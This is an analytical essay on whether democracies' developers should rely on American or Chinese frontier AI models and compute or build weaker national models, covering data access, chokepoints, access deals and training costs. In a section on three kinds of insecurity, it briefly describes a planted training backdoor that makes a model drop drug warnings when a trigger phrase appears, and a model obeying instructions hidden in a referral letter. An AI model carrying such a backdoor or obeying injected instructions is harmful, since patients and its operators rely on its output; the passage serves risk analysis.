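# Using foreign AI models and computing power: what developers in democracies trade between capability and security

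## What developers depend on and why it may force a choice

The strongest general-purpose AI models, which researchers call frontier models, come almost entirely from companies in the United States and China. Developers elsewhere mostly build on models that others trained and machines that others own. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) calls the two countries producer states and the rest, to varying degrees, dependent states. A developer in a dependent state, whether a company, a laboratory or a public body, can rent a frontier model, download a somewhat weaker one or use one built at home. These options differ in quality and in what a foreign company, or the government with authority over it, can later do to the developer. This risk became harder to ignore in June 2026, when a United States government order led the American company Anthropic to switch off its two most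 advanced models for every user worldwide.

Suppose a company in Seoul sells record-keeping software to hospitals and wants to add a tool that reads a doctor's notes and drafts the discharge letter, including the list of medicines the patient takes home. It could send the notes to an American frontier model. It could download a Chinese model, such as one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and run it on its own servers. Or it could use A.X K1, a model that a consortium led by SK Telecom built with Korean government funding. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of such national projects from the Washington think tank CNAS, dates the model to December 2025. If all three wrote equally good letters, the company would have little reason to send patients' notes abroad. But suppose the American model overlooks a dangerous drug combination half as often as the other two. The company would then have to decide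 how much risk to patients' privacy it will accept in exchange for safer letters.

### Weights, training and compute

A modern AI model is a large network of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. During training, an algorithm feeds the network examples, checks its output and adjusts the connections to reduce errors. The resulting strengths are the model's weights, in effect a very large file of numbers. Inference means running the trained network to get answers, such as turning a set of notes into a letter. Training and inference both need compute, which means specialised chips and the data centres and power to run them.

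The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. It attributes recent progress more to further training after the main run and extra computing power when models are used than to larger models. A developer with good model weights but few chips therefore probably gets less from those weights than it would have a few years ago.

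Weights matter for control because anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model without asking permission. However, researchers still understand the inner workings of models poorly, so a hospital supplier can tell little from the weights about how a model was made and cannot determine what it learned in training.

### Four ways to obtain a model

Hosted access is the easiest option. The Seoul company sends each note to a machine that the provider or its cloud partner controls and gets a letter back. That machine usually has to process the note in readable form, so the provider could read it too, even if the contract promises not to keep it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that a closed model's developer can also change the safety filters, monitor use, revoke access or shut the system down. These powers help a developer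 stop criminals, but the developer could use them just as effectively against a hospital supplier.

Developers who store data with a foreign company may expose it to a foreign government. Chatham House, a London think tank, describes growing unease, even among allies, about the American CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets the authorities compel companies headquartered in the United States to provide access to data they store at home or abroad. Chinese rules require companies that store data in China to give the state access.

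A closed model can also run on the customer's own site under licence, but the customer still depends on the vendor. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) says that running a model on an organisation's own servers keeps weights, inputs and outputs inside the corporate network and ends dependence on outside services, including their outages and sudden price rises. That is too optimistic for a licensed closed model. The vendor owns the weights and has every reason to lock the file and let the licence expire, because a customer who can copy the file can also leak it. The customer also needs updates. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) point out in *The Compute Coalition* that a version running in a local data centre falls behind without continuing access to the provider.

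The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model file, and anyone may download it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy*, drawing on work by Kapoor and colleagues, lists five properties of such releases: wider access, more room to customise, the ability to adapt and run the model locally, no way to recall it and no way to monitor its use. The last two worry safety researchers but are the main attraction for the Seoul company, which can also train the model further on its own discharge letters. These advantages hold only if the company runs the model itself. If it uses the same Chinese model through the developer's website, it is back to hosted access, with a Chinese host.

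Chatham House judges reliance on foreign open models "significantly better" than reliance on foreign proprietary ones, but warns that it may still amount to dependence, partly because the developer may keep the next version to itself. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise dependent states to keep lawful copies of the weights, and the machines to run them, rather than count on a download site staying open.

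Developers get the most control by training a model themselves, though how much depends on how far back one traces the model's data and computation. In *Project Greenhouse*, Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026) call a model "fully open and sovereign" only if every dataset and every computation that went into it is public, so that outsiders could reproduce it. A national model that starts from someone else's weights fails this test if the original training data and recipe are secret. The researchers met this standard with a reranker, a component that sorts search results by relevance. They used only a handful of graphics processors for most of their experiments and found the reranker competitive with ones built on open-weight models. But they had to stop tracing somewhere, and they accepted widely used public datasets, one of them from Microsoft, as a starting point.

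A search component falls far short of a general-purpose model, which the group says it is not trying to build. CNAS records that SK Telecom trained A.X K1 on at most 1,536 Nvidia chips and that the main run took about 73 days. OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 chips of a newer Nvidia type by December 2025, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The comparison is loose because a data centre may do much more than one training run, but a medical-software firm clearly has less computing power than either.

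| Way of obtaining a model | Who can read the data | Who can change the model | Who can stop the service | Who could steal the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Customer, provider, host, and governments that can compel them | Provider, possibly without notice | Provider, host or their governments | Intruders or insiders at the provider or host |
| Closed model licensed for the customer's site | Customer; vendor too if the software reports back | Vendor, through updates; customer as far as the licence allows | Vendor, by ending the licence or the updates | The customer's staff, or intruders on its network |
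| Downloaded weights on own machines | Customer | Customer; the original developer before release | Nobody abroad, while the machines last | The original is public; only the customer's adapted version is worth stealing |
| Own model on own machines | Developer | Developer | Nobody abroad, while the machines last | Intruders or insiders at the developer |

### Concentrated compute and what it lets a state do

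CNAS calculates that about 90 per cent of the computing power for developing and running frontier AI is in the United States and China. It bases this figure on a count by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. In May 2025, 74.5 per cent of the capacity in Epoch AI's dataset was in the United States, 14.1 per cent in China and 4.8 per cent in the European Union. The count is now old, and it covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI compute and less than 4 per cent of the chips Google designs for itself. Epoch AI warns that a country's true share could easily differ by five percentage points or more.

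Developers in other countries rent much of this capacity through cloud services, so ownership is a better guide than location to who can refuse a customer. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to a separate Epoch AI dataset.

CNAS concludes that building a national data centre merely moves a country's exposure from one layer of American technology to another. Nvidia supplies the processors for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects in the CNAS index. Relying on a hosted model is riskier than relying on foreign chips, because the provider can cut off access overnight, while a chip seller can refuse future shipments but cannot easily disable chips already installed.

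In *Weaponised interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) explain how this kind of concentration gives some states power. Newcomers to a network tend to connect where most others already have, so a few hubs carry much of the traffic. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where a few observers could see everyone else. It can also limit or penalise others' use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

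A state may have the power to obtain information from a network without the power to cut other countries off from it, or the reverse. Farrell and Newman found that the United States and its allies could do both in financial messaging. On the internet, the United States could oblige companies to hand over information, but it had no domestic institutions through which to demand that they cut other countries off. To do that, a government needs a legal instrument as well as a hub on its own soil. Woodward and Rogoyski see a handful of products and the cloud infrastructure behind them as the hub for AI, and they read the June 2026 order as a chokepoint closing.

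### Three harms inside the word "insecure"

People who call a foreign model insecure may mean any of three things. The first is loss of service, where the tool stops writing letters. The second is loss of secrets, where patients' notes or a developer's weights reach someone who should not have them. The third is hidden manipulation, where someone else has shaped what the tool writes, even though it still works and nothing leaks. For example, a backdoor planted in training might make the model omit a drug warning whenever a certain phrase appears, or the model might obey an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a referral letter.

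The chokepoint effect can cause loss of service, and the panopticon effect can cause loss of secrets. Neither covers manipulation, which is more serious for AI than for the networks Farrell and Newman studied because AI output is harder to check. Two banks can compare the payment message one sent with the message the other received, but a hospital that uses AI to draft a discharge letter has no original to check the draft against. Users notice an outage within minutes, but a leak may go undetected for years, and a slanted answer may pass for an ordinary mistake.

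Remedies therefore need matching to harms, and most cover less than they seem to:

- An access guarantee from Washington would make it less likely that the letters stop. The provider could read the notes as before.
- A second foreign supplier also protects the service, but it increases the number of companies that handle the notes.
- Confidential computing, hardware that keeps data encrypted from the operator of the machine, addresses loss of secrets. The operator can still pull the plug.
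- A data centre in Korea run by an American company keeps the notes in the country physically, but the CLOUD Act follows the company's headquarters.
- Downloaded weights on the company's own machines deal with foreign withdrawal and with a foreign host's view of the notes, and leave in place anything the original developer trained into the model.

Woodward and Rogoyski similarly match measures to risks for states. Domestic machines for inference, which cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, guard against a foreign supplier revoking access. National control over data, with legal power to audit the systems that use it, limits how much sensitive information foreigners can see. Independent testing and trained staff, at tens of millions a year, help a country judge what it has bought. Testing and staff come closest to a defence against manipulation, but they are easy to leave out of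 a budget because they add no visible computing capacity.

### Developers that rent the model and developers that rent the ground

The Seoul company depends on a model that somebody else trained. A company such as OpenAI trains its own frontier models but may still depend on foreigners for places to put its machines. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100-megawatt data centre and found that delay costs more than any other outside factor they examined. Each year of delay costs about $550 million for a US site worth roughly $10 billion over its life. They estimate that the typical wait from project approval to running chips is 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, before any delay from the recent war with Iran, compared with 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. An American laboratory can therefore have a commercial reason to build in a Gulf monarchy even though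 it is based in a producer state.

Unlike the hospital supplier, the laboratory owns its model, so nobody abroad can withdraw it. But the weights have to be on the foreign machines to run there, which makes theft a leading danger, though it hardly concerns a company using a public download. The laboratory could also lose service because of a host government's decision or a missile strike; Iran's military has publicly threatened OpenAI's planned data centre in the Emirates. Phillips-Robins and colleagues observe that a state can tax, inspect and regulate a data centre on its soil, but does not automatically control the models that a foreign company trains there.

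### Two ways the choice might dissolve

The company in Seoul is forced to choose only if it can't get the better letters without the foreign exposure. The letters and the exposure might be separable in two senses.

A developer may not need lasting access to the best supplier to get good results. Some tasks may not need a frontier model. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a June 2026 workshop, treats the line between uses that can manage with "good enough" AI and uses that need the frontier as critical and often unresolved. Other tasks may need the frontier only for a while. The company could spend a year using the American model to write and test its software, or to produce examples for training a smaller model (called distillation, which a supplier's terms may forbid), and keep the results when access ends. To find out whether it needs lasting access, the company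 can work out how much worse the letters would get, and for how long, if the connection were cut tomorrow.

A company may also be able to separate access to a foreign model from exposure to the supplier and its government. It would keep using the best model every day, under legal or technical arrangements that prevent outsiders from reading the notes, altering the answers or ending the service. The test of those arrangements is what the supplier could still do on an ordinary working day. Stanford FSI expects countries to pursue both kinds of separation together, negotiating assured access to foreign models while building domestic capacity in case the assurance fails.

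Surviving a cut-off and keeping information private are separate problems. Software that the American model helped to write keeps working after a cut-off, but the supplier may have seen every line of it. A licensed copy in the hospital's basement keeps the notes private but becomes outdated once the updates stop. Dependence on the best model can also vary within one product. A downloaded or national model may easily handle turning notes into clear Korean prose, while the company may still want the best model available for only one part, the check for dangerous drug combinations, where a missed case can kill.

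## The case for using the best foreign model and bargaining for access

If missing a dangerous drug combination can kill a patient, the Seoul company has good reason to rent the model that misses the fewest, whatever country it comes from. Several policy writers think democracies should reason the same way. In their view, countries should import the best models and put the effort they would have spent building a national model into making the supply dependable.

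Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes this case most fully in *Import Imperatives*. He writes for "middle powers", countries with advanced economies but no frontier developer of their own. Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026) reach a similar position in *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, written for the Tony Blair Institute, the former British prime minister's policy organisation. They define sovereignty as a state's ability to make deliberate choices about AI, which does not require owning every chip and model. They argue that no state can maximise control over its systems, access to the best capability and consistency among its policies all at once.

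### Weaker AI as a security problem

Leicht starts with competition, arguing that firms with worse AI lose customers to firms with better AI. AI-written regulatory filings and legal challenges may overwhelm a government with worse AI. He writes that a country whose defenders use weaker models than its attackers is "accepting a security deficit it cannot afford". For example, a hospital group that avoids a foreign model to protect its records could lose them to hackers who use that model.

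Leicht argues in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that no fixed level of AI capability is enough in contests such as cyber defence or financial trading, because the minimum depends on the opponent's AI. This is a response to the usual objection that most work needs only a good-enough model. The United States Studies Centre at the University of Sydney applies the point to Australia, identifying malware detection and battlefield support for troops as uses where the best model, with the least delay, improves defence. Australia waited two months for Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic restricted to trusted cybersecurity organisations.

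This argument is weaker than it looks when the attackers are ordinary criminals, because if they use a model that anyone can download, the defender can use it too. The defender is at a disadvantage when the attacker has stolen a frontier model, has bypassed its safeguards or works for a state that produces such models. Leicht accepts that nobody knows whether better AI will favour attackers or defenders. In a June 2026 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he conceded that a few months' lead in research may matter little while a new product still takes two years to leave the factory. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) offers four scenarios instead of a single forecast.

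### The price of the alternative

The United States Studies Centre cites a forecast that training one frontier model will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Leicht estimates everything a coalition of democracies would need to reach the frontier, which comes to about $500 billion over four years and roughly three million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips. He calls these figures educated guesses and thinks a six-month delay would add at least $100 billion. Europe, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Britain and Australia could afford this together, but he doubts that any treasury would pay its share for a project with no clear customers. The Centre adds that France, Japan, South Korea, India and others have already invested billions in domestic AI without matching the leading American or Chinese models.

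In Leicht's worst case, a country funds a weaker national model and believes it is catching up. Ministers who have spent a few hundred million on it will wait another year before admitting failure, and meanwhile they may press businesses and public offices to use it.

But he concedes in the interview that if the frontier matters as much as he fears, and the United States is as unpredictable as some allies now think, then only a frontier model of one's own gives certainty, and every other strategy is a hedge. Importing is therefore the best policy only if the frontier matters enough to make relying on weaker models dangerous and the United States is predictable enough for agreements to hold.

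### Ways to make supply safer

Leicht separates three risks that call for different remedies. A supplier may raise prices or quietly offer a worse version, and customers are protected if they can switch suppliers. It may ration access when chips run short, and customers can reduce the effect by using data centres in several countries. It may also cut a country off, in which case the country needs secure machines for its most sensitive work and a weaker model to fall back on.

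**Notice clauses** are the cheapest protection. A supplier promises, say, six months' warning before it retires or changes a model, and the Seoul company uses that time to test its letters on another one. Leicht considers standard terms a poor basis for anything strategic because young companies keep changing their prices and products, and customers can rarely enforce the terms. A better contract would fix some of that, but it would not bind the supplier's government, and a company that obeys a lawful order to stop service can usually cite the order as its excuse.

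**Government-level guarantees** are a more ambitious option. Chatham House recommends bilateral agreements that set out access, data rights and the conditions under which either side may suspend the arrangement. The closest British example, an informal memorandum, has gone badly. Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, reports that efforts to revive it have stalled over Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules. According to Leicht, American negotiators had also brought food standards into the talks. In *Import Imperatives* he praised much of the deal as a step in the right direction, but by June he preferred agreements with the AI companies themselves, because Washington can reopen a deal between governments over any unrelated dispute.

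His preferred bargain with the companies is **compute for access**. A country offers a site and power for a large data centre, and the company promises to sell there whatever it sells in the United States. In *Cut Off*, Leicht adds a penalty: a company that breaks the promise loses the electricity and is left with an expensive building it cannot use. This gives the company its own reasons to lobby against any attempt by Washington to restrict exports.

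None of the existing deals he discusses contains such a guarantee. He thinks a country would have to deliver about a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years, much faster than Germany typically manages even for smaller sites. The penalty would also hurt the host if its own hospitals and ministries ran their models in the same building.

The economist Cristina Caffarra objects to the whole bargain. In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, Caffarra (2026) complains that its supporters would have Europe concede almost anything for access, including energy and permitting incentives for American cloud companies. Leicht has since proposed that European manufacturers also integrate their data and expertise with American models, so that each side needs the other. In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, Caffarra (2026) replies that this moves dependence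 "down a level from the cloud into the factory". She argues that the side controlling the combined system will take most of the profit, even if the contract provides for fair shares. She is right that securing access does not secure profit. A guarantee of the best model at the American price would keep a German machine-builder's software running but still leave the builder with a thin margin.

**Tiers of trusted partners** would determine in advance who gets the strongest models. The United States Studies Centre wants allies to have priority and, where necessary, the most powerful systems to be limited to security agencies and vetted organisations. It also wants independent experts, including national AI safety institutes, to test models so that Washington blocks only those with a proven problem. Parts of such a system exist. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that Anthropic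 planned to give Mythos to 150 more organisations across more than 15 countries, though the US Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access.

But Washington assigns the tiers and can keep its criteria secret. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains that, under a recent executive order, the US government expects to preview certain models before any trusted partner does, and that a classified threshold determines which models. Close allies are not guaranteed access either. War on the Rocks points out that American companies have structured access to Genesis, a US government AI programme, while Britain and Australia, America's partners in the AUKUS defence pact, received no equivalent. *Locked in*, by the British think tank IPPR, records that the United States asked AI companies to hold back new models from Britain's AI Security Institute. That is a problem for the Australian proposal,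 which relies on such institutes to reassure Washington.

**Using several suppliers** gives developers good protection against one company's prices or outages. Sim, Smith and Kakkad (2026), in *Technological Chokepoints*, another Tony Blair Institute report, note that software now lets developers switch between models through a single connection. Changing cloud provider is much harder, and fewer than 1 per cent of British cloud customers do it in a year. But a second American model gives little protection against an American government order that covers both models.

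**Hosting a licensed model at home** still leaves the licence and updates under foreign control, and suppliers hesitate to put valuable weights in buildings they consider poorly guarded. Song and colleagues warn that technology firms sell "sovereignty as a service", including local clouds that appear to offer control but deepen dependence.

### What the Netherlands could withhold

If promises are weak, a country might back them with something the supplier needs. No middle power has more leverage of this kind than the Netherlands, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on advanced chips.

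*The Future's Not Set*, guywj's reply to Leicht, concludes that ASML gave the Netherlands almost no real leverage in the negotiations over chip export controls and attracted extra American pressure. The essay attributes this to "escalation dominance", meaning that the United States can raise the stakes in defence, finance and trade, and the Netherlands cannot respond comparably.

Timing makes the Dutch position worse. If the government stopped sales of new chipmaking machines, chipmakers would keep using the installed ones, and American AI companies might not face a shortage for a year or more. A Dutch hospital that lost access to a hosted model would be affected the same day. Refusing to service installed machines would have a faster effect, but it would first hurt chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea, whose governments the Dutch would want on their side. American law complicates even this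 option, because US export rules already cover some chip equipment made abroad with American technology, as Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes.

Brookings expects Washington to respond to any serious attempt at independence with licence conditions on advanced chips, tighter terms in cloud contracts, pressure through security ties or trade measures on semiconductors. Leicht adds tariffs on unrelated goods and cuts in intelligence sharing, which would hurt Europe badly while Ukraine's security is at stake. A threat is credible only if the country making it would rather carry it out than back down. The Netherlands is unlikely to impose an embargo and suffer those reprisals to avoid a two-month wait for a model. It could more plausibly refuse the next American request to restrict ASML's sales to China, since refusing would earn money at first. But this would invite retaliation and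 might strengthen China, which the Dutch also have reason to fear.

Other assets have limits of their own:

- Energy is useful against a particular company, since a host government can make its power contract conditional on continued access. It gives little hold over a company that has enough power elsewhere.
- The United States Studies Centre sees critical minerals as a sensible investment for Australia. It would use Australia's contribution to collective security to persuade Washington, and does not propose an embargo.
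- Song and colleagues want countries to combine their purchases because suppliers favour large, organised buyers. Leicht thinks this worked better for ordinary software, which costs almost nothing to copy. Every AI answer uses scarce computing power, so a supplier short of chips may lose little by turning a customer away. Britain accounts for only about 3 per cent of world cloud demand, according to Sim and colleagues.

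A coalition could offer more in exchange for access than a single country could. IPPR describes one British camp that would accept dependence and negotiate the best terms available, and another that would build technology that foreigners depend on in return. IPPR does not fully side with either. It judges that Britain is unlikely to control a chokepoint alone, even after ambitious reform, and advises the country to manage its dependence on American models by pooling strengths with other middle powers until together they become "indispensable".

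But ASML was already indispensable, so a coalition would add only the ability to absorb retaliation, and only if its members stayed together. Leicht expects Britain, Japan and South Korea to protect their own relationships with Washington first. The Americans may encourage them to do so. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter telling partners in a US-led supply-chain group not to join "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with American expectations. guywj accepts that Washington could draw members away one by one, but argues that the attempt is worth making because the chokepoints already exist and a failed coalition would cost far less than a failed $500 billion laboratory.

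The two Tony Blair Institute reports are consistent on this point. Sim and colleagues argue that leverage works best as a deterrent that allies hold in reserve, and that countries weaken it by using it routinely. Brookings goes further and advises against treating these assets as instruments of pressure at all, because that framing would invite the confrontation a middle power wants to avoid.

### When the supplier's government acts on security grounds

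Economic pressure works by imposing economic losses on a country that refuses. American officials may accept those losses if they believe that foreign access to a model would help attackers break into power stations. They may even see a threat from an ally as evidence that they should not trust that ally.

Leicht reasons that a model American companies can buy freely cannot be very dangerous, so a contract for equal access to it should hold. For restricted models, he says, a country needs shared security standards that cover the cyber defences of the firms that get access and their ties to China.

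The first half of that argument is weak. Leicht calls the June 2026 suspension a red herring because American customers lost the models too, so foreigners were treated no worse. According to Brookings, the order required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals, and Anthropic cut off everyone only because it could not check nationality in real time. A company with better identity checks could have cut off only foreigners. Washington reversed the order in under three weeks. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) treats the reversal as part of a volatile approach to controlling AI.

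The second half is stronger because it addresses the reason for the refusal. An ally that can show secure data centres, vetted users and a competent testing institute gives American officials less to fear, though it still has to accept their decision.

### The F-35 and Galileo

Allies have had tiered access to American technology before. The F-35 fighter programme admitted foreign partners at three levels, based on how much they contributed to development costs. Only Britain joined at the top level, with Italy and the Netherlands below it. Partners won manufacturing work and some influence over the aircraft, but *Access denied?* (Hunt, 2025) reports continuing criticism that export customers cannot access its core technology and software code.

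Mutual dependence gives a partner only limited protection, as Turkey's experience with the F-35 fighter shows. Turkey had helped pay for the aircraft, and its factories made hundreds of parts for it. The United States still expelled Turkey from the programme in 2019 because it had bought a Russian air-defence system, which Washington called a security risk. The United States accepted the cost and found other suppliers for the parts.

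Europe took the other course with satellite navigation and built its own system, Galileo. The American military runs GPS and deliberately degraded its civilian signal until 2000. European governments went ahead with Galileo despite objections from Washington, and its first services began in 2016 after roughly €10 billion of spending. Europeans could keep using GPS in the meantime. In 2004 Europe and the United States agreed to make their signals compatible, and ordinary phones now use both. Galileo is the better precedent for those who think allies can build an alternative without breaking the alliance. But it also restricted access by membership, and Britain, which had helped to build it, lost access to its encrypted government signal after leaving the EU.

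The F-35 and Galileo are both imperfect precedents for AI. An air force that loses American support still has its jets, which become less capable as parts and software updates run out, but a developer that rents a hosted model can lose access in an afternoon. Renting is therefore riskier than the F-35 example suggests. Becoming independent would also be harder in AI than it was with Galileo. Europe could finish Galileo years late because a position fix that matches GPS stays useful for decades, whereas a model that matched today's best in fifteen years' time would not be competitive. Leicht's estimate of the cost of reaching the frontier is also dozens of times what Galileo had cost by 2016.

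### Substitutes and the price of insurance

The economist Tera Allas thinks much of this debate exaggerates how helpless a cut-off country would be. *AI and sovereignty* (Allas, 2026) lists four ways to cope with losing an import. A buyer can use a close substitute, as bakers could use synthetic vanillin if Madagascar stopped selling vanilla. It can also make the same product another way, return to older technology, or rebuild the industry from scratch at great expense. The Seoul company could do versions of the first three: switch to another model, use a conventional drug-interaction database with ordinary software, or have doctors write the letters themselves.

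Allas treats sovereignty as insurance, so a country should ask how likely it is to lose access and how much a home-grown alternative would reduce the damage. Suppose the company puts the chance of losing its American model at 5 per cent a year. Switching would cost 2 billion won if it were unprepared, but 500 million with a tested fallback. The fallback would save 1.5 billion won if the model were lost, so it is worth paying up to 5 per cent of that, or 75 million won, a year for it. Allas adds that some of this spending is useful even if the cut-off never comes, because it builds skills and bargaining power.

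Leicht's point about contests is the main objection. Synthetic vanillin works regardless of what Madagascar does, but a bank that falls back on last year's model for cyber defence faces attackers who still use the newest ones. The calculation also assumes that the substitute will be available when needed. An American order could send thousands of foreign customers to the same few alternatives on the same day, when computing power is already scarce. A fallback that the company has reserved or can run itself is therefore more useful than one it hopes to rent.

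Leicht accepts the need for such a reserve and suggests that European allies could keep a developer such as France's Mistral as a joint fallback. Someone would have to pay that developer to keep training weaker models for as long as the American ones remain on sale.

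## The case for building models at home even if they are weaker

Governments that fund national models are willing to bear that expense. *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan* (Daws, 2026) reports that the British government's science advisers fear the country will become a "high-value AI customer". George Williamson, who heads the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, wants home-built AI because a foreign supplier could cut Britain off, according to *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026). Hardly anyone expects national models to match the best American ones soon, so the policy makes sense only if a weaker model is worth having.

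*Against Comparative Advantage* makes the fullest case for building models at home even if they are weaker. Its author served on the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, which rejected a proposed "BritGPT" as a poor use of public money, and now worries that such advice repeats an old mistake. In 1969 the World Bank advised South Korea to make machinery instead of steel, because the country had no iron ore and little domestic demand for steel. South Korea built the POSCO steelworks anyway, and by 1981 the Bank was calling POSCO the world's most efficient steel producer. The essay concludes that countries create some of their strengths by investing in them.

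The comparison with POSCO makes catching up in AI look easier than it is. Japanese steelmakers sold POSCO their technology and helped its engineers learn to use it, whereas frontier AI companies guard their methods. Steelmaking also changed slowly enough for a newcomer to catch up. But the essay proposes something much less ambitious than an AI version of POSCO. Countries would keep buying American frontier models and train their own as a fallback.

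### What a weaker model is good for

No middle power can compel an American company to sell it a frontier model. The companies increasingly vet the users of their most capable systems, partly to prevent misuse and partly to stop rivals from copying them. Washington has also begun to treat access as a diplomatic favour. According to reports cited in *Against Comparative Advantage*, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told the Japanese government on a trip to Japan that selected Japanese banks would get Anthropic's Mythos. A supplier can also slow a customer's service or lower its usage limits, so Washington can apply pressure without cutting the customer off.

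Downloaded models are the obvious alternative, but according to the essay they probably won't remain good enough. Alibaba kept the weights of its latest two Qwen models private, and Meta withheld those of Muse Spark partly on safety grounds. Chinese companies may keep publishing theirs, but the uses that most need a strong model, such as national security, are also the ones where relying on China is riskiest for a democracy. A national laboratory would try to build a model better than the other downloadable models its country trusts.

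If the Seoul company already has a good American or French model on its own servers, a Korean model is worth only what it adds. In the earlier insurance example, a tested fallback was worth up to 75 million won a year to the company. A thousand similar companies could justify spending up to 75 billion won a year, roughly $50 million, but a free downloadable model would provide most of that insurance. The case for a national model therefore gets stronger if AI companies publish fewer good models, or if a country has reason to distrust the companies that still do.

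A national model could also improve the terms on which a country buys foreign ones. A supplier can raise its price only until the customer would do better with the next-best model, so a stronger alternative lowers the price even if nobody switches. This gives the country leverage over a company that wants revenue. It gives less leverage over a government that restricts a model on security grounds, though a country with its own model still loses less by refusing that government's demands.

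The argument about expertise is harder to test. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that frontier laboratories have accumulated know-how that money alone does not buy. Engineers who only adapt other people's models get little practice in assembling trillions of words of training data or rescuing a training run that goes wrong halfway through, and those who want it may move to California. Teams can learn quickly when they have something to build. The University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack* recounts that the engineers behind Isambard-AI, Britain's most powerful public AI computer, had neither a data centre nor an operations team in late 2023, yet launched the machine less than two years later. That is good evidence that a country can acquire such skills, but it does not show how quickly it would lose them.

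Expertise is also hard to maintain with a model kept only as a fallback. The essay points out that leading companies improve their models with data from users. A model held in reserve has few users, so its developers have little to learn from and ministers have little reason to renew its budget. A national model therefore needs regular use, preferably for tasks where control matters more than a small difference in quality.

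Home-built models are best suited to jobs that involve secrets, where a ministry may want to know everything that went into a model. Training at home does not guarantee this. SK Telecom's engineers trained A.X K1 on about 10 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, taken from web pages, code, books and synthetic text. Knowing that the model is Korean does not help a hospital find out who wrote those web pages or which model generated the synthetic text. Developers can show what went into a model only by publishing their data and methods, or at least letting an inspector see them.

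### Why last year's model is affordable

Woodward and Rogoyski cite Epoch AI's estimates that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown 2.4 times a year since 2016 and 3.5 times a year since 2020. This cost covers energy and a share of the hardware's price. At the faster rate, a frontier run two years after a $100 million one would cost about $1.2 billion. Woodward and Rogoyski report projections as high as $3 billion per model for late 2027.

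The hardware is a larger obstacle than the training run. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips, the normal size for frontier work in 2026, costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. Industrial electricity costs about twice as much in Europe as in the United States, and new grid connections can take years.

Research from 2024 found that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer can get the same result after a year with about 35 per cent of the original computing power, even without better chips.

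Together the two trends explain what a smaller country can afford. Suppose that today's best model cost $1 billion to train. With costs growing 3.5 times a year, last year's best cost about $290 million. A newcomer using today's methods could reach that level for 35 per cent of the price, or about $100 million. The level of two years ago would cost about $10 million. Each year of delay therefore divides the price by about ten, which gives a rough formula:

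lag in years = log(F ÷ B) ÷ log(9.9)

F is the cost of today's frontier run, and B is the country's budget for its own run. The figure 9.9 is the 3.5-fold growth in spending multiplied by the 2.83-fold yearly gain in efficiency.

A country with a smaller budget cannot match the leaders' models from this year, because the leaders use the better algorithms too and spend much more. A country that spent $100 million every year would start one year behind and fall another six or seven months behind each year. To keep the lag constant, it would have to raise its spending as fast as the leaders do.

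The formula gives only a rough estimate. With the slower growth rate of 2.4, last year's level would cost about $150 million instead of $100 million. Better chips and training on a stronger model's outputs both reduce these costs. But the formula leaves out failed experiments and salaries, and research staff account for a quarter to half of development costs. It also covers only the main training run. Later training and everyday use need chips too, so a country with a small cluster could lag further than the formula implies.

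### What the national programmes have produced

The CNAS index now tracks 184 government-backed projects, and CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 67 countries with at least one. Forty per cent of those countries have only one. Investment is even more concentrated than the projects, with the United Arab Emirates and Japan accounting for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed amount. CNAS warns that these totals mix announced plans with money already spent.

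About 70 per cent of infrastructure and model projects had a foreign partner when the index appeared in April 2026, but the share had fallen to 63 per cent by the August update. Four-fifths of the projects with a foreign partner, or about half of all projects, involve an American company. The real figure could be higher, because the 37 per cent without a disclosed foreign partner may still run on imported chips.

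About 40 per cent of the model projects train a model from scratch, a record share, because more governments fear losing access to a foreign base model. CNAS judges that all of the resulting models lag far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Of the projects that adapt an existing model and name it, most use an American one, usually Meta's Llama. Alibaba's Qwen has spread to five countries since 2025.

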